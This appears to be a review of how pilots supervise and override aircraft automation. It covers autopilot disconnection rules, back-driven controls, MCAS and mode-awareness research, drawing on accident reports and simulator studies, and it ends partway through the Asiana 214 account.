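Under the FAA's guidance, an autopilot should disconnect when the pilot applies enough force to show an intention to overpower it. Outside the approach, about 11 kg is enough. But the guidance also allows a design that keeps the autopilot engaged, as long as overriding it creates no hazard, even if the pilot suddenly lets go. A manufacturer may reduce the hazard with an alert and a crew procedure.

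The FAA told the AAIB that it did not think the Saab 2000 would meet the current rule, because full automatic trim could make the pilot's inputs ineffective. EASA said it could not judge whether the aircraft would comply without detailed design data and tests.

The AAIB made five recommendations. It asked EASA to have the Saab's autopilot modified. It also asked both regulators to check other aircraft types and to accept only designs in which a significant force on the controls disconnects the autopilot and the trim does not oppose the crew. The AAIB's *SAAB 2000, G-LGNO* (2024) records the regulators' responses.

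EASA decided in 2017 that making the Saab's autopilot disconnect when a pilot applies force to the controls would be out of proportion to the risk, though simpler improvements might help. It issued an airworthiness directive for the aircraft in 2018. Sweden's accident investigators had also opposed the recommended changes, calling the modification of a whole fleet "a very invasive measure" that only particularly serious safety concerns could justify (SHK, 2016).

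The FAA replied in 2016 that it knew of no other large airliner without at least one of three safeguards: an autopilot that disconnects when a pilot applies force to the controls, one that disconnects when a pilot uses the trim switch, or a cut-out that detects a pilot opposing the trim. EASA's review then led British regulators to look at the BAe 146, a four-engined jet that was not among the AAIB's 22 types. In February 2022, the UK Civil Aviation Authority ordered a modification to the BAe 146 so that either pilot's trim switch would disconnect the autopilot. The Saab was therefore probably not the only airliner with this kind of weakness.

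The regulators accepted only part of the proposed change to their guidance. Under EASA's version, published by 2021, automatic trim should not oppose the crew in a way that causes unacceptable aircraft motion, but manufacturers can still rely on an alert and a procedure. The AAIB rated this "Not Adequate" because the G-LGNO incident had shown that a startled crew could miss the alerts. The FAA said in 2017 that disconnecting the autopilot by force might not be feasible on some older designs. In June 2024, the FAA expected to publish its revised guidance that September, and the AAIB was waiting to see whether it would rule out opposing trim even on aircraft with alerts.

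The disagreement is mainly about how much to rely on the crew to diagnose the problem. An alert helps only if the pilots notice it and connect it to the autopilot. Disconnection by force works even if they have misunderstood the situation, because their mistaken response triggers it.

### When pilots think the autopilot is still on

Pilots can also believe they are fighting the autopilot when it has already disconnected. A January 2016 case at first looked like a clear example. A BAe ATP cargo aircraft, G-BUUR, was approaching Guernsey at night in a strong crosswind. The co-pilot pressed the autopilot disconnect button but heard no tone, and the controls felt stiff. Both pilots kept trying to disconnect the autopilot, then abandoned the landing close to the runway. During the climb, the two elevators separated.

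The flight recorder showed that the autopilot had disconnected at about 220 feet, roughly when the co-pilot first pressed the button. The AAIB (2016) suggested that the tone might have sounded without either pilot noticing it. Neither had looked at the display to confirm the autopilot's status. Tests found no fault, but the investigators could not rule out an intermittent one.

A later incident made a fault more plausible. In April 2021, the co-pilot of another ATP, SE-LPS, disconnected the autopilot on approach to the Isle of Man. This crew did check their displays, which appeared to show that the autopilot was off. But both pilots felt resistance, and the cockpit recording confirmed that no tone had sounded. The commander pressed a button that temporarily releases the autopilot's motors from the controls, felt the resistance disappear and landed normally.

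The autopilot's manufacturer identified a possible cause, a fault that nobody has reproduced. When a pilot presses the disconnect button, its metal contacts may bounce and produce several rapid electrical pulses. These could switch off the autopilot computer but leave the clutches of its motors engaged. The display and the flight recorder would then show the autopilot as off, and the pulses could cancel the tone, but the motors would stay connected to the controls. The AAIB (2022) concluded that this could explain what happened on G-BUUR. It could only partly explain SE-LPS, where the commander's release button should not have worked with the co-pilot's autopilot.

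G-BUUR is therefore weak evidence that pilots imagine resistance when they miss a tone. The co-pilot may have been right that something was resisting his control inputs and wrong only about whether the autopilot was still flying the aircraft. If so, looking at the display would have corrected his belief about the autopilot but made the stiff controls even harder to explain.

A case in December 2021 gives better evidence of the reverse error. The commander from SE-LPS was flying another ATP, SE-MAJ, and heard no tone when he disconnected the autopilot. He pressed the button again and remembered the display still showing it as engaged. The recorded data show it had disconnected on the first press, and there was no unusual resistance. Investigators later found water and corrosion inside the unit that produced the tone. His earlier experience may have made him quicker to suspect a fault, but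 it also helped on SE-LPS, where he had already read about a similar incident and knew which button to press.

### The cost of automatic disconnection

An autopilot that disconnects easily may disconnect by accident. Saab raised this objection to letting the trim switches disconnect the autopilot, and argued that G-LGNO's disoriented crew might have fared worse without the autopilot. The AAIB concluded instead that an autopilot that disconnected when the pilot applied force to the controls would have prevented the loss of control, because it would have disconnected soon after the aircraft rose above 2,000 feet, before much opposing trim had built up.

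An unnoticed disconnection can be dangerous. In September 2007, the autothrottle of a Boeing 737-300 approaching Bournemouth disconnected without the crew realising. The engines stayed at idle, and the speed fell 25 knots below the intended approach speed. The autopilot, still engaged, trimmed the nose up to stay on the descent path. When the crew applied full thrust, the nose rose to 44 degrees and the aircraft stalled before they recovered. Override played no part in this incident.

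Pilots can also be confused when an autopilot only partly disconnects. On older 737s, force on the column could switch the autopilot to a mode that followed the pilot's control movements. Boeing found that crews might not notice or understand the change. From January 2015, it made the autopilot on new 737s disconnect completely instead.

The danger of an unintended disconnection depends on how it happens. A pilot who disconnects the autopilot by pulling hard on the column already has hold of the controls, but if a pilot brushes a switch while nobody is flying by hand, the aircraft may drift until someone notices. Designers can make accidental disconnection less likely by requiring a substantial force, as on the A300, or a sustained press, as on the Fokkers. A loud tone helps pilots notice a disconnection, although the ATP incidents show that they cannot always count on hearing it. The AAIB's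 report contains no figures on how often such safeguards fail, but the known override events give good reason to accept some unintended disconnections, provided the autopilot disconnects before the trim has moved far.

In the Sumburgh incident, G-LGNO's co-pilot shared the commander's mistaken belief that the autopilot was off, so having a second pilot was no safeguard without a check. The aircraft's operator later introduced a procedure that requires one. Whenever the autopilot disconnects, even automatically, the flying pilot presses the disconnect button and announces the disconnection. The monitoring pilot then checks the display and the switches before confirming it aloud.

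## Do people notice controls that the automation moves?

Pilots can feel an autopilot resist when they oppose it, but most of the time they only watch it. Some aircraft have back-driven controls, which the automation moves to show what it is commanding, while in others the controls stay still. Few experiments compare the two designs directly. The available evidence favours controls that move, but crews have missed large movements within arm's reach. Most of this evidence concerns people watching a machine, unlike the experiments on sticks linked between pilots.

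### The makers' reasons

On an airliner with mechanical controls, the autopilot's motors pull on the same linkages as the pilots, so the column moves whenever the autopilot acts. Fly-by-wire breaks this connection, so Boeing added motors to keep the controls moving, as Cartmell, Borgens and colleagues describe in a patent, *System for backdrive of flight deck controls during autopilot operation*. The autopilot sends its command to the flight computers, which calculate where the column, wheel and pedals would be if a pilot had given that command. The motors then move the controls to those positions, and sensors report where the controls are so that the system can correct any error.

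The patent gives two main reasons for using motors to move the controls. Pilots who see and feel the controls move can tell what the autopilot is doing and whether it looks appropriate. When a pilot takes over, the controls are already in the right place, which avoids a sudden movement of the elevator or other control surfaces.

Boeing (2000) made the same case in a press release from the Farnborough Air Show, in which its chief 777 pilot said "there's no question how our planes are responding". The release claims support from human factors research but names no study, and Boeing issued it to sell aircraft.

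Airbus's sticks stay centred under autopilot. AviationPros' *Fly-by-wire Primer* (2000), an edited reprint from an Airbus magazine, explains that the designers rejected back-driven feedback and links between the sticks because both would have made the system more complex, more expensive and less reliable. Pilots get feedback from the aircraft's response instead.

It is also less obvious what a moving stick should show on an Airbus. A conventional column reflects the elevator's position, but in an Airbus's normal flight mode, pulling or pushing the stick commands a certain g-force, and the computers move the elevator to produce it. When the pilot lets go, the computers hold the aircraft at 1 g, moving the elevator through turbulence while the stick stays centred. A stick that copied the elevator would therefore make movements that no pilot makes when flying by hand. One that showed the commanded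 g-force would look more familiar, but it would not show how much the elevator had to move to produce it.

Boeing's autothrottle moves the thrust levers. On the Airbus A320, according to the FAA, the pilot places the levers in fixed notches, called detents, and the levers do not move automatically. In normal flight they stay in the climb detent while the engines speed up and slow down.

A human factors team at the FAA (1996) reported Airbus's argument for fixed levers. Airbus suggested that a moving lever may mislead pilots because it shows only the thrust the system has commanded, which may not be what the engines are producing. The A320 relies instead on mode annunciations, clearer engine displays and a symbol that shows whether the speed is rising or falling. The objection is sound, but it applies to any command signal, since none can confirm that the response has happened.

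The FAA team could not decide whether fixed levers and unlinked sticks met pilots' needs, because experts disagreed about what feedback pilots required. It found that crews tended to discover unexpected automation behaviour from the aircraft's speed or path, or from a control that moved unexpectedly, rather than from displays of the automation's status. This supports using controls that move, but it also suggests that crews often learn of a problem only from its effects.

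### Moving and fixed thrust levers

The most direct comparison of the two lever designs comes from the Dutch National Aerospace Laboratory. In *Pilot performance in automated cockpits*, Folkerts and Jorna had eight recently licensed pilots fly with both designs in a motion simulator. They measured how many problems and failures the pilots correctly detected, how quickly the pilots detected them, and how well the pilots knew what the thrust was doing.

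Pilots typically detected problems sooner with moving levers and were more certain of their thrust estimates. They also preferred the moving levers after trying both systems. They were new to both, so familiarity is unlikely to explain the preference. But eight beginners are a small and unusual sample, and experienced A320 pilots may have learned to get the same information from the displays.

The researchers were surprised that levers strongly attracted pilots' attention when they stayed still but were expected to move. Folkerts and Jorna suggest that the levers mainly gave pilots quick feedback on changes they had intended, and did less to alert them to unexpected events. For example, a pilot who selects a higher speed expects the levers to advance and will probably check that they do, while a pilot who has not requested a change has no such reason to look. If this is right, moving levers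 help least when a supervisor does not suspect that anything is wrong.

*British Airways Airbus A320 Pilots' Autothrust Survey* (Last and Alder, 1991) reported the views of pilots at one of the first airlines to fly the A320. It concluded that fixed levers made it easier to engage autothrust and select standard power settings, while moving levers gave better information about what autothrust was doing and made it easier to disengage. The airline suggested that levers in future aircraft keep their detents but move between idle and climb power. The survey collected opinions, so it does not show whether pilots had overlooked anything because the levers didn't move.

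### A column that follows the autopilot

*Pilot problem detection during manual and automated flight* (Van Den Eijkel, Landman and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment at Delft University of Technology on what pilots notice when the autopilot moves the control column. Twenty professional pilots flew a moving simulator of a Piper Seneca, a small aircraft with two propellers. Each pilot faced two slowly developing problems, once while flying by hand and once with the autopilot on. Four other flights, two of them with unrelated faults, made the problems harder to anticipate.

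In the icing scenario, the elevator gradually lost effectiveness and the nose tended to rise. The autopilot held the nose down by moving the column forward. After 92 seconds the column reached its limit and the aircraft began to stall. In the engine scenario, the left engine lost all power over 60 seconds. The autopilot kept the aircraft on its heading by turning the control wheel, which reached 30 degrees to the right.

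| Problem | Control | Mean time to detection | Most common first cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Icing | Autopilot | 77.7 s | Column movement (12 of 20) |
| Icing | By hand | 69.8 s | Nose tending to rise (20 of 20) |
| Engine failure | Autopilot | 20.4 s | Engine pressure gauge (13 of 20) |
| Engine failure | By hand | 20.8 s | Aircraft motion (13 of 20) |

With the autopilot on, 12 pilots noticed the icing because the column moved. The other eight noticed only when the aircraft began to stall, although by then the column had moved all the way forward. When flying by hand, two pilots also detected the icing only at the stall, apparently because they had been correcting for it without realising. The difference in detection time between hand flying and autopilot was not quite statistically significant for icing (p = 0.058), and there was no sign of a difference for the engine failure (p = 0.888).

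Touching the control column seems to have helped pilots a great deal in noticing the problem. Of the 13 pilots who kept their hands on the column during the automated icing flight, 11 detected the problem before the stall, compared with only one of the other seven. On average, pilots with their hands on the column noticed it 23 seconds sooner. But the pilots chose where to put their hands, and more watchful pilots may have been more likely to hold the column. An experiment in which half the pilots were told to hold it could separate the two explanations.

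In the engine failure, by contrast, none of the thirteen pilots who had their hands on the controls named the wheel's movement as the first cue. They may still have been able to feel it. If the wheel turned steadily, it had moved only about 10 degrees by the average time of detection, while the pressure gauge had begun to fall immediately. The pilots also had to set the thrust themselves, and five first noticed the falling airspeed. A moving control adds little when an instrument shows the problem sooner and the pilot is already reading it.

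The pilots could notice the column moving without knowing why. Many mistook the icing for runaway trim, a jammed elevator or a shift in the load, and only six named ice as the plausible cause. All the pilots correctly diagnosed the engine failure, for which they had engine instruments. In the icing scenario they had no trim indicator, and some said this made the problem harder to detect and diagnose.

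Van Den Eijkel and colleagues conclude that back-driven controls are important for detecting such problems. Their experiment supports this, but it had no condition in which the column stayed still under autopilot. With a still column, the twelve pilots who relied on its movement would probably have noticed the ice only at the stall, because the simulator offered almost no other cue. An airliner would normally give alerts in both scenarios, so back-driven controls could help much less there. The participants had also been asked to call out anything abnormal, which would have made them more alert than a crew in the middle of a long flight.

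A 1985 incident suggests that a less alert crew may miss the movement of a control. A China Airlines Boeing 747 lost power in one engine while cruising on autopilot. As the FAA team describes it, the captain was unaware of the engine failure partly because the autopilot compensated until it reached its limits. The 747 has conventional controls that move with the autopilot, so the wheel would have turned in front of him during this time. When he disconnected the autopilot, the aircraft rolled rapidly and dived steeply before he recovered.

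### Sticks that follow the autopilot

There is even less evidence on back-driven sidesticks. Summers, Shannon and colleagues (1987), in *Fly-by-Wire Sidestick Controller Evaluation*, ran a large simulator study at NASA with 62 pilots. It mainly examined whether the two pilots' sticks should be linked, but one of its three tests compared ways of coupling the autopilot to the stick. Later researchers have cited the result on linked sticks. The summary by Uehara and Niedermeier, for instance, reports that result and does not mention the autopilot test. Because the study's best-known finding concerns the link between the pilots' sticks, it should not count as evidence for back-driven sticks.

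In *Features of active sidestick controllers* (1995), Hegg, Smith and colleagues at Honeywell recommended that airliners use active sidesticks that are linked to each other and move with the autopilot. They argued that these sticks would give pilots the same cues as traditional columns. Their argument assumes that pilots use those cues.

The European project EFAICTS developed both kinds of coupling between 2018 and 2022 for a tiltrotor, an aircraft that can fly like a helicopter or an aeroplane. *Ergonomic impact and new Functions induced by Active Inceptor integration in CockpiTS*, the project's summary on the European Commission's research site CORDIS, describes final evaluations in which ten very experienced pilots completed 14 simulator trials lasting about 50 hours. It reports better awareness, safety and crew coordination, and less workload, "in most of the cases". These general conclusions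 cover a package that included links between pilots, several ways of moving the sticks under autopilot, and forces that warned of flight limits, but they do not isolate the effect of a stick that follows the autopilot or show how much sooner it helps pilots detect an error.

The project's method was also better suited to improving a design than to testing it impartially, because pilots took part from the start of development to the final evaluation (Binet and Perret, 2022, *Development and Evaluation of Coupling Modes and Haptic Functions*). Their involvement probably made the sticks more usable, but people who have helped shape a system may judge it more kindly than newcomers would.

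### Turkish Airlines 1951

A moving control helps only if the supervisor can perceive the movement, notices it, and understands what it means. Accident investigations show that crews have failed at different steps.

On 25 February 2009, Turkish Airlines flight 1951, a Boeing 737-800, was approaching Amsterdam when a faulty radio altimeter gave a height of minus 8 feet. The autothrottle moved both thrust levers to idle, as if the aircraft were about to touch down. According to the Dutch Safety Board's 2010 report, the mode annunciator displayed "RETARD", the mode used in the flare.

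The levers stayed at idle for about 100 seconds. The crew would have expected this at first, even with a working altimeter, because the aircraft had joined the descent path from above and had to lose both height and speed. The sign of trouble came later, when the aircraft slowed to its target speed and the levers did not move forward.

Folkerts and Jorna's pilots found it striking when a lever they expected to move stayed still. The Turkish crew had the same kind of cue but did not react to it. They were completing the landing checklist late, and the first officer was still flying under the captain's instruction, with a third pilot in the cockpit as a safeguard. A pilot has to be thinking about thrust at the right moment to notice that a lever has not moved.

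The crew reacted when the stick shaker, which vibrates the column to warn of a stall, activated at about 460 feet. The first officer pushed the thrust levers forward but let go when the captain took control. The autothrottle was still engaged and moved the levers back to idle. Nine seconds passed between the warning and full thrust, by which time the aircraft had stalled too low to recover. Nine of the 135 people on board died.

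Fixed levers would have given the crew no more information about the fault. But the accident contradicts Boeing's claim that its controls leave no question about what the aircraft is doing. A lever at idle correctly showed what the autothrottle was commanding, and for much of the approach the crew also wanted idle. The lever could not show that the autothrottle was commanding it for the wrong reason. Levers that the autothrottle moves also stay still in some modes, which mattered in the crash of Asiana flight 214 in 2013.

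### Sriwijaya Air 182

The levers gave a less ambiguous sign on Sriwijaya Air flight 182. The Boeing 737-500 was climbing out of Jakarta on 9 January 2021 when the autothrottle began to reduce thrust. Friction or binding in its mechanism stopped the right lever from moving, so the autothrottle kept pulling the left one back, and the gap between them grew for more than a minute.

The unequal thrust pulled the aircraft to the left, while the autopilot turned the control wheel to the right to oppose it. A monitor should have disconnected the autothrottle when the thrust became too uneven, but it acted late because it received an incorrect signal from the spoilers, the wing panels that help the aircraft roll. Meanwhile, the crew were changing course to avoid bad weather and handling an air traffic control instruction to stop climbing at 11,000 feet.

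The crew showed no sign of responding to the levers before the aircraft began to roll out of control. Near 10,900 feet, the autopilot disconnected and the aircraft banked more than 45 degrees to the left. It crashed into the sea within half a minute, killing all 62 people on board. In its 2022 report, Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee (KNKT) suggested that the crew had trusted the automation and seen what they expected to see, so they monitored the levers and the flight path less actively.

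The crew may have noticed the control wheel but misread it. They had asked for a right turn, and the wheel was turned to the right. The KNKT thought that this, together with too little attention to the display of the aircraft's attitude, could have led them to believe that the aircraft was banking too far right, which would explain why their response worked against recovery. The back-driven wheel correctly showed the autopilot's command, but a pilot who took it for the aircraft's response would have got the direction of the bank wrong.

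### The Boeing 737 MAX

In the 737 MAX accidents, the automation moved the trim. The MAX's engines are larger than those on earlier 737s and mounted further forward. When the nose was high relative to the airflow, the engines produced extra lift that made the column feel too light as the aircraft neared a stall. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to compensate. If a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up and a sensor measured a high angle between the wing and the airflow, MCAS tilted the stabiliser to lower the nose.

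At low speed, MCAS could move the stabiliser by 2.5 degrees at 0.27 degrees per second, so one full command lasted a little over nine seconds. It used only one angle-of-attack sensor at a time. A pilot could interrupt it with the trim switches on the control wheel, but it started again if the sensor still showed a high angle five seconds after the pilot released the switches. Pulling back on the column did not stop MCAS, although it stopped other automatic trim on the 737.

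The movement was easy to see and hear because two large trim wheels beside the pilots' knees turn noisily with the stabiliser. But the wheels also turn on ordinary flights, because another function, the speed trim system, adjusts the stabiliser while pilots fly by hand, so pilots had good reason to treat a turning wheel as normal.

Before the first accident, the pilots' manuals did not describe MCAS, because the FAA had agreed to Boeing's request to leave it out. During certification, Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise an unwanted MCAS command and begin to counter it within about three seconds. Boeing expected them to use the column and trim switches and, if necessary, follow the existing runaway trim procedure, which used two cut-out switches to turn off the stabiliser's electric motor.

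The NTSB found in 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests of this assumption had reproduced the stabiliser's movement but not the sensor failure that might cause it. A false sensor reading would also set off the stick shaker and warnings about airspeed and altitude, so an airline crew would have to recognise several problems at once rather than the one the test pilots faced.

Lion Air crews experienced this failure on two consecutive flights in October 2018. On the first flight, the captain noticed that the trim ran nose-down whenever the first officer stopped trimming. A third pilot was in the cockpit, and the crew used the cut-out switches and flew on to Jakarta. The remedy worked even though the captain blamed the wrong system, later reporting that the speed trim system had run in the wrong direction.

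The next day, 29 October, the same aircraft took off as Lion Air flight 610. MCAS commanded the nose down more than 20 times, mostly in the last six minutes. The captain was clearly responding to its effects, since he repeatedly trimmed against it, but the crew did not use the cut-out switches. The stick shaker was vibrating, the two pilots' instruments disagreed, and the first officer was searching the handbook for the unreliable airspeed procedure. The runaway trim procedure described continuous movement, whereas MCAS stopped and started. The captain then handed control to the first officer, whose trim inputs were too short to offset the commands. All 189 people on board died.

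After the accident, Boeing and the FAA told pilots that a false sensor reading could cause repeated nose-down trim and directed them to the runaway trim procedure. The crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 had this information when the same kind of failure occurred on 10 March 2019. About 35 seconds after MCAS first acted, the first officer called for the cut-out switches.

By then the stabiliser was well out of trim. The engines were still at take-off thrust, and as the speed rose, the force of the air made the trim wheel too hard to turn by hand. The flight data indicate that the crew later turned the electric trim back on, which allowed MCAS to act again. The aircraft dived into the ground, killing all 157 people on board. The crew had identified the trim as the problem much sooner than the crew of Lion Air 610, but it was already hard to correct.

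Regulators grounded the MAX, and the FAA allowed it to return to service in November 2020 after changes to the software, procedures and training. MCAS now compares two sensors and does not act if they disagree. It acts only once each time the angle becomes too high, and it cannot move the stabiliser too far for pilots to control the aircraft with the column alone. Pilots must train for MCAS failures in a simulator. The trim wheels still turn when MCAS moves the stabiliser, but safety no longer depends on the crew recognising within seconds that the movement is wrong.

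## Why do supervisors lose track of the automation's mode?

The Lion Air 610 crew's manuals did not describe MCAS, but supervisors more often lose track of modes they have trained on, even though a display names the active one. Mode awareness means knowing the automation's present mode, what it is doing in that mode and what it will do next. A supervisor who lacks it may make a mode error by giving a command that suits one mode while the automation is in another. Nearly all the research on this problem is about supervising machines.

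### Same input, different effect

Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, describe an airliner in which pilots enter either a vertical speed or a descent angle on the same display. A descent of 2,500 feet per minute and one of 2.5 degrees look almost the same there, and the pilot has to check a separate indication to know which one the autopilot will follow. An aircraft moving at 140 knots covers about 14,180 feet of ground per minute, so an angle of 2.5 degrees gives:

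14,180 × tan 2.5° ≈ 620 feet per minute

A pilot who wants to set a descent angle but has the vertical speed mode active can descend about four times too fast. Confusion over vertical modes contributed to the crash of an A320 in France in 1992, where the accident report attributed the abnormally fast descent to an unintentional command by a crew who believed a different mode was active (Rosenkrans, 2008, *Autoflight Audit*). In the Nagoya accident, engaging the autopilots would normally have helped the crew return to the descent path, but in go-around mode the autopilots commanded a climb.

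Early automation changed mode only when its operator gave a command. Modern flight systems also change mode without one, for example when an autopilot reaches the selected altitude and switches from climbing to holding it. They also change mode to protect the aircraft. If a 737-300 pilot selects a climb so steep that the aircraft loses too much speed, the autopilot switches from vertical speed mode to a mode that gives priority to speed. The rate of climb can then change sharply without any action by the crew.

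A setting elsewhere in the system can also change the mode. In 1979, a DC-10 stalled over Luxembourg while climbing. The NTSB thought the captain might have pulled the autothrottle's speed knob, perhaps unintentionally, when he set a new speed. This would have changed the autothrottle's mode, which would have switched the autopilot from holding an airspeed to holding a rate of climb. At high altitude, the engines could not sustain that rate, so the autopilot kept raising the nose.

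The same input can activate different modes at different times. Before an A320 crashed at Bangalore in 1990, a pilot selected a lower altitude. Sarter and Woods explain that the aircraft was within 200 feet of its previous target altitude and had begun to capture it. During that phase, selecting a lower altitude activated "open descent", a mode in which the engines idle and the aircraft lowers its nose to maintain speed. The pilot probably did not know that the capture phase had begun, and so had no reason to expect a mode change. The crew discovered the problem ten seconds before impact, too late for the engines to recover from idle.

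### The cruise-control example

The same problem can occur in a much simpler machine. Andre and Degani (1997), in *Do You Know What Mode You're In?*, analyse an incident that happened to Degani on a rainy night. He set his car's cruise control at 40 mph in slow traffic. When the traffic sped up, he pressed the accelerator and drove at 60 mph for about ten miles, forgetting that the cruise control was still engaged. At his exit, he lifted his foot to let the car slow down on the ramp. When the speed fell just below 40 mph, the cruise control applied power, and he lost control of the car as it entered an empty intersection.

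The relevant part of the system has four states:

```
Off -- switch on --> Ready -- press "set" --> Holding 40 mph

|      ^
                              press accelerator |      | speed falls to 40 mph

v      | (no command needed)

Overridden
```

The driver can switch the system to "Off" from any state. If the driver brakes while the system is holding a speed or overridden, the system enters a fifth state, in which it stores the speed but does nothing until the driver presses "resume".

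At 60 mph with a foot on the accelerator, the driver could be in either of two states:

| | Ready | Overridden |
|---|---|---|
| What the driver can see | Switch is on | Switch is on |
| Who controls the speed | Driver | Driver |
| What happens when the driver lifts their foot | Car keeps slowing | Car slows to 40 mph, then holds that speed |

The car had no light to show that the cruise control was engaged, so even a driver who had memorized this diagram could not tell from the controls what would happen next. The driver had to remember the system's state, and Andre and Degani argue that a display should make this unnecessary. Tapping the brake would have prevented the surprise in either state, but a driver who did not suspect a problem had no reason to brake.

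### Surveys and simulator tests

Airline pilots have far more modes to keep track of. In the early 1990s, Sarter and Woods studied the flight management system of the Boeing 737-300, which can follow a programmed route and vertical profile. They sent a questionnaire to 887 pilots at one airline, and 135 replied. About two-thirds agreed that the automation still did things that surprised them, and 45% agreed that it had modes or features they did not understand. Pilots who had been surprised may have been more likely to reply, which would make these figures too high. However, an earlier survey of Boeing 757 pilots by Earl Wiener also found that the automation still surprised more than half of them.

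The pilots' descriptions are more informative than their ratings. Sixty-three reports concerned vertical navigation, the modes that manage climbs and descents, often because pilots could not picture the path the computer had calculated. Another 54 concerned rejected data entries, largely because the airline was using three slightly different versions of the software. Twenty-eight reports concerned mode changes that happened without a command, mostly the protective change out of vertical speed mode.

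Sarter and Woods then designed a simulator test around these problems. Twenty airline pilots each flew an hour-long trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco in a fixed simulator, with an instructor acting as the other pilot and as air traffic control. Fourteen had experience on the 737-300, and six were finishing their training on it. Fewer than six of the twenty had trouble with any of the routine tasks, such as changing the route. They did much worse when the researchers probed their understanding of the modes:

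| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Describe how to abort a take-off at 40 knots | 16 of 20 left out disconnecting the autothrottle |
| Predict the two main mode displays during take-off | 15 of 20 could not name both |
| Say at what height go-around mode becomes available | 15 of 20 did not know |
| Describe how to leave approach mode near the runway | 7 of 20 knew no method, and 7 mixed working and useless ones |
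| Engage a mode after entering a new target | 7 of 20 forgot at least once |

In an aborted take-off, the effect of pulling back the thrust levers depends on the autothrottle's mode. Below 64 knots, the 737-300's autothrottle pushes the levers towards take-off power, so they move forward again if the pilot pulls them back without disconnecting it. Above that speed, they stay where the pilot puts them. Of the 16 pilots who left out the step of disconnecting the autothrottle, three realised their mistake when asked about it directly, and two said they would hold the levers back by hand. Even among the four who answered correctly, one was following what he took to be standard procedure and did not know the reason for it.

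Experience helped with some tasks. Five of the six trainees forgot to engage a mode after entering a target, compared with two of the fourteen experienced pilots. But most of the tasks in the table tested what pilots could explain or predict, not whether they noticed a change as it happened. The researchers came closer to testing that when they removed the radio signal that marks the descent path. The indication disappeared from a display the pilots were looking directly at, yet some took several minutes to notice. They had to notice that something was missing, as the Turkish Airlines crew had to when the thrust lever in front of them failed to move.

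The same researchers later ran a full-mission simulation of the A320, one of the most automated airliners of its time. Crews still made mode errors, and the automation still surprised them. The A320's automation also did more on its own, which seemed to create more situations in which crews could intervene late or not at all.

### Discovery from the aircraft's behaviour

Woods and Sarter (1998) drew on these studies and on incident reports in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*. They concluded that crews generally discover a misunderstanding of the automation from the aircraft's unexpected behaviour, such as flying through the altitude where it should have levelled off, rather than from the automation's status displays. The FAA's human factors team had reached a similar conclusion in 1996.

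One surveyed 737-300 pilot described how this can happen. Air traffic control had told the crew to cruise at 29,000 feet instead of the planned 31,000, but they did not update the cruise altitude in the computer. The aircraft reached the point where it should have started down and stayed level. By the time the crew worked out why, its speed had fallen from 280 to 190 knots. When they started down, the computer commanded 6,000 feet per minute to get back to the descent path, and the speed rose to the aircraft's limit.

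Pilots sometimes learn of a mode change only after someone outside the cockpit notices its effects. Rosenkrans quotes a report from a 737-700 captain whose aircraft was turning to a new heading when it flew into another aircraft's wake. The turbulence made the autoflight system switch from heading mode to one that follows the pilot's control movements. Neither pilot noticed until a controller gave them a corrective heading, when they were about 70 degrees off course.

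Incident reports probably exaggerate how often crews miss the displays, because a pilot who notices the wrong mode on the annunciator and corrects it within a few seconds has nothing to report. A 1995 simulator experiment that Rosenkrans cites avoids this bias because the researchers caused the mode changes themselves. Eleven of the 12 pilots deviated significantly from their intended flight path, although the display showed each change normally.

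### Looking at the annunciator

Eye-tracking can show whether pilots look at the annunciator. Boeing highlights each mode change by briefly displaying a green box around the new mode's name, but Rosenkrans reports that Boeing's research found pilots still missed 30–40% of the changes.

Björklund, Alfredson and Dekker (2006) tracked the eyes of both pilots in simulated airline flights. The crews relied little on the mode annunciator and paid it very little attention when they were not expecting a change. They also often left out the spoken callouts that procedures required. Neither habit had an obvious effect on their mode awareness in the flights observed, because they kept track of the autopilot in other ways. A pilot who has just pressed a button and sees the aircraft respond may not need to read the mode's name, but the risk of losing track is greater when the automation changes mode on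 its own.

Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens (2007) tested pilots with harder events. *What's it doing now?* (Mumaw, 2000) appears to describe the same experiment before its results were available. Twenty Boeing 747-400 pilots, ten captains and ten first officers, each flew from San Francisco to Los Angeles in a simulator. Air traffic control changed their runway, altitude and speed, which forced them to leave their programmed path and rejoin it. The researchers also made the annunciator display false modes, twice for pitch and once for the autothrottle, to see whether pilots would notice.

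The pilots watched basic flight information, such as speed and height, much more than the automation's status indications. They often failed to check that a mode they had selected was active, and missed automatic changes. In other cases, they looked at the annunciator but did not work out what the mode meant for the aircraft. Eye-tracking can therefore overstate mode awareness, since it records where pilots look but not whether they understand what they see. The crews in the 2006 study suggest that it can also understate mode awareness.

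Airlines have tried to make pilots check the mode by requiring them to call out every change. According to the FAA's *ACT ARC Rec 16-3* (2016), a recommendation on airline training, research on this method has produced mixed results. Operators told an investigating group that the callouts were a burden. Crews often missed them when busy and thought it counterproductive to announce normal, expected changes. But if pilots announce only the changes they notice and consider important, the callouts are least likely to catch the changes that surprise them.

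A second pilot may not catch the mode changes that the first one misses. *Concurrent Pilot Instrument Monitoring in the Automated Multi-Crew Airline Cockpit* (Jarvis, 2017) tracked the eyes of 17 Boeing 737 crews. With the autopilot on, both the flying and the monitoring pilots looked less at the main flight display and more at the navigation display. Jarvis suggests that some accidents blamed on too little monitoring may result from two pilots monitoring the same things. The mode annunciator is usually at the top of the main flight display, so the pilots may both miss a mode change, although a general shift of gaze does not show which changes the crews missed.

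*Analysis of Pilot Monitoring Skills and a Review of Training Effectiveness* (Mumaw, Billman and Feary, 2020), a more recent work for NASA, questions whether pilots should be taught to scan more systematically. It treats monitoring as making sense of the situation rather than scanning the instruments. On this view, pilots look for what they expect, given their understanding of the situation. If they do not know that a mode can change at a certain point, they may not look at the annunciator when it does, even if they have learned a rule about scanning.

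### Asiana 214

On 6 July 2013, Asiana Airlines flight 214, a Boeing 777, was making a visual approach to San Francisco in good weather. The flying pilot was an experienced captain who was new to the 777. An instructor was monitoring him, and a third pilot sat behind them. According to the NTSB's 2014 report, the aircraft was too high, so the flying pilot tried to descend faster by selecting a mode called flight level change.

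In this mode, the aircraft climbs or descends to the altitude selected on the control panel. The crew had already selected 3,000 feet in case they had to abandon the landing. The aircraft was below that, so the autopilot started a climb and the autothrottle added power. The flying pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle.

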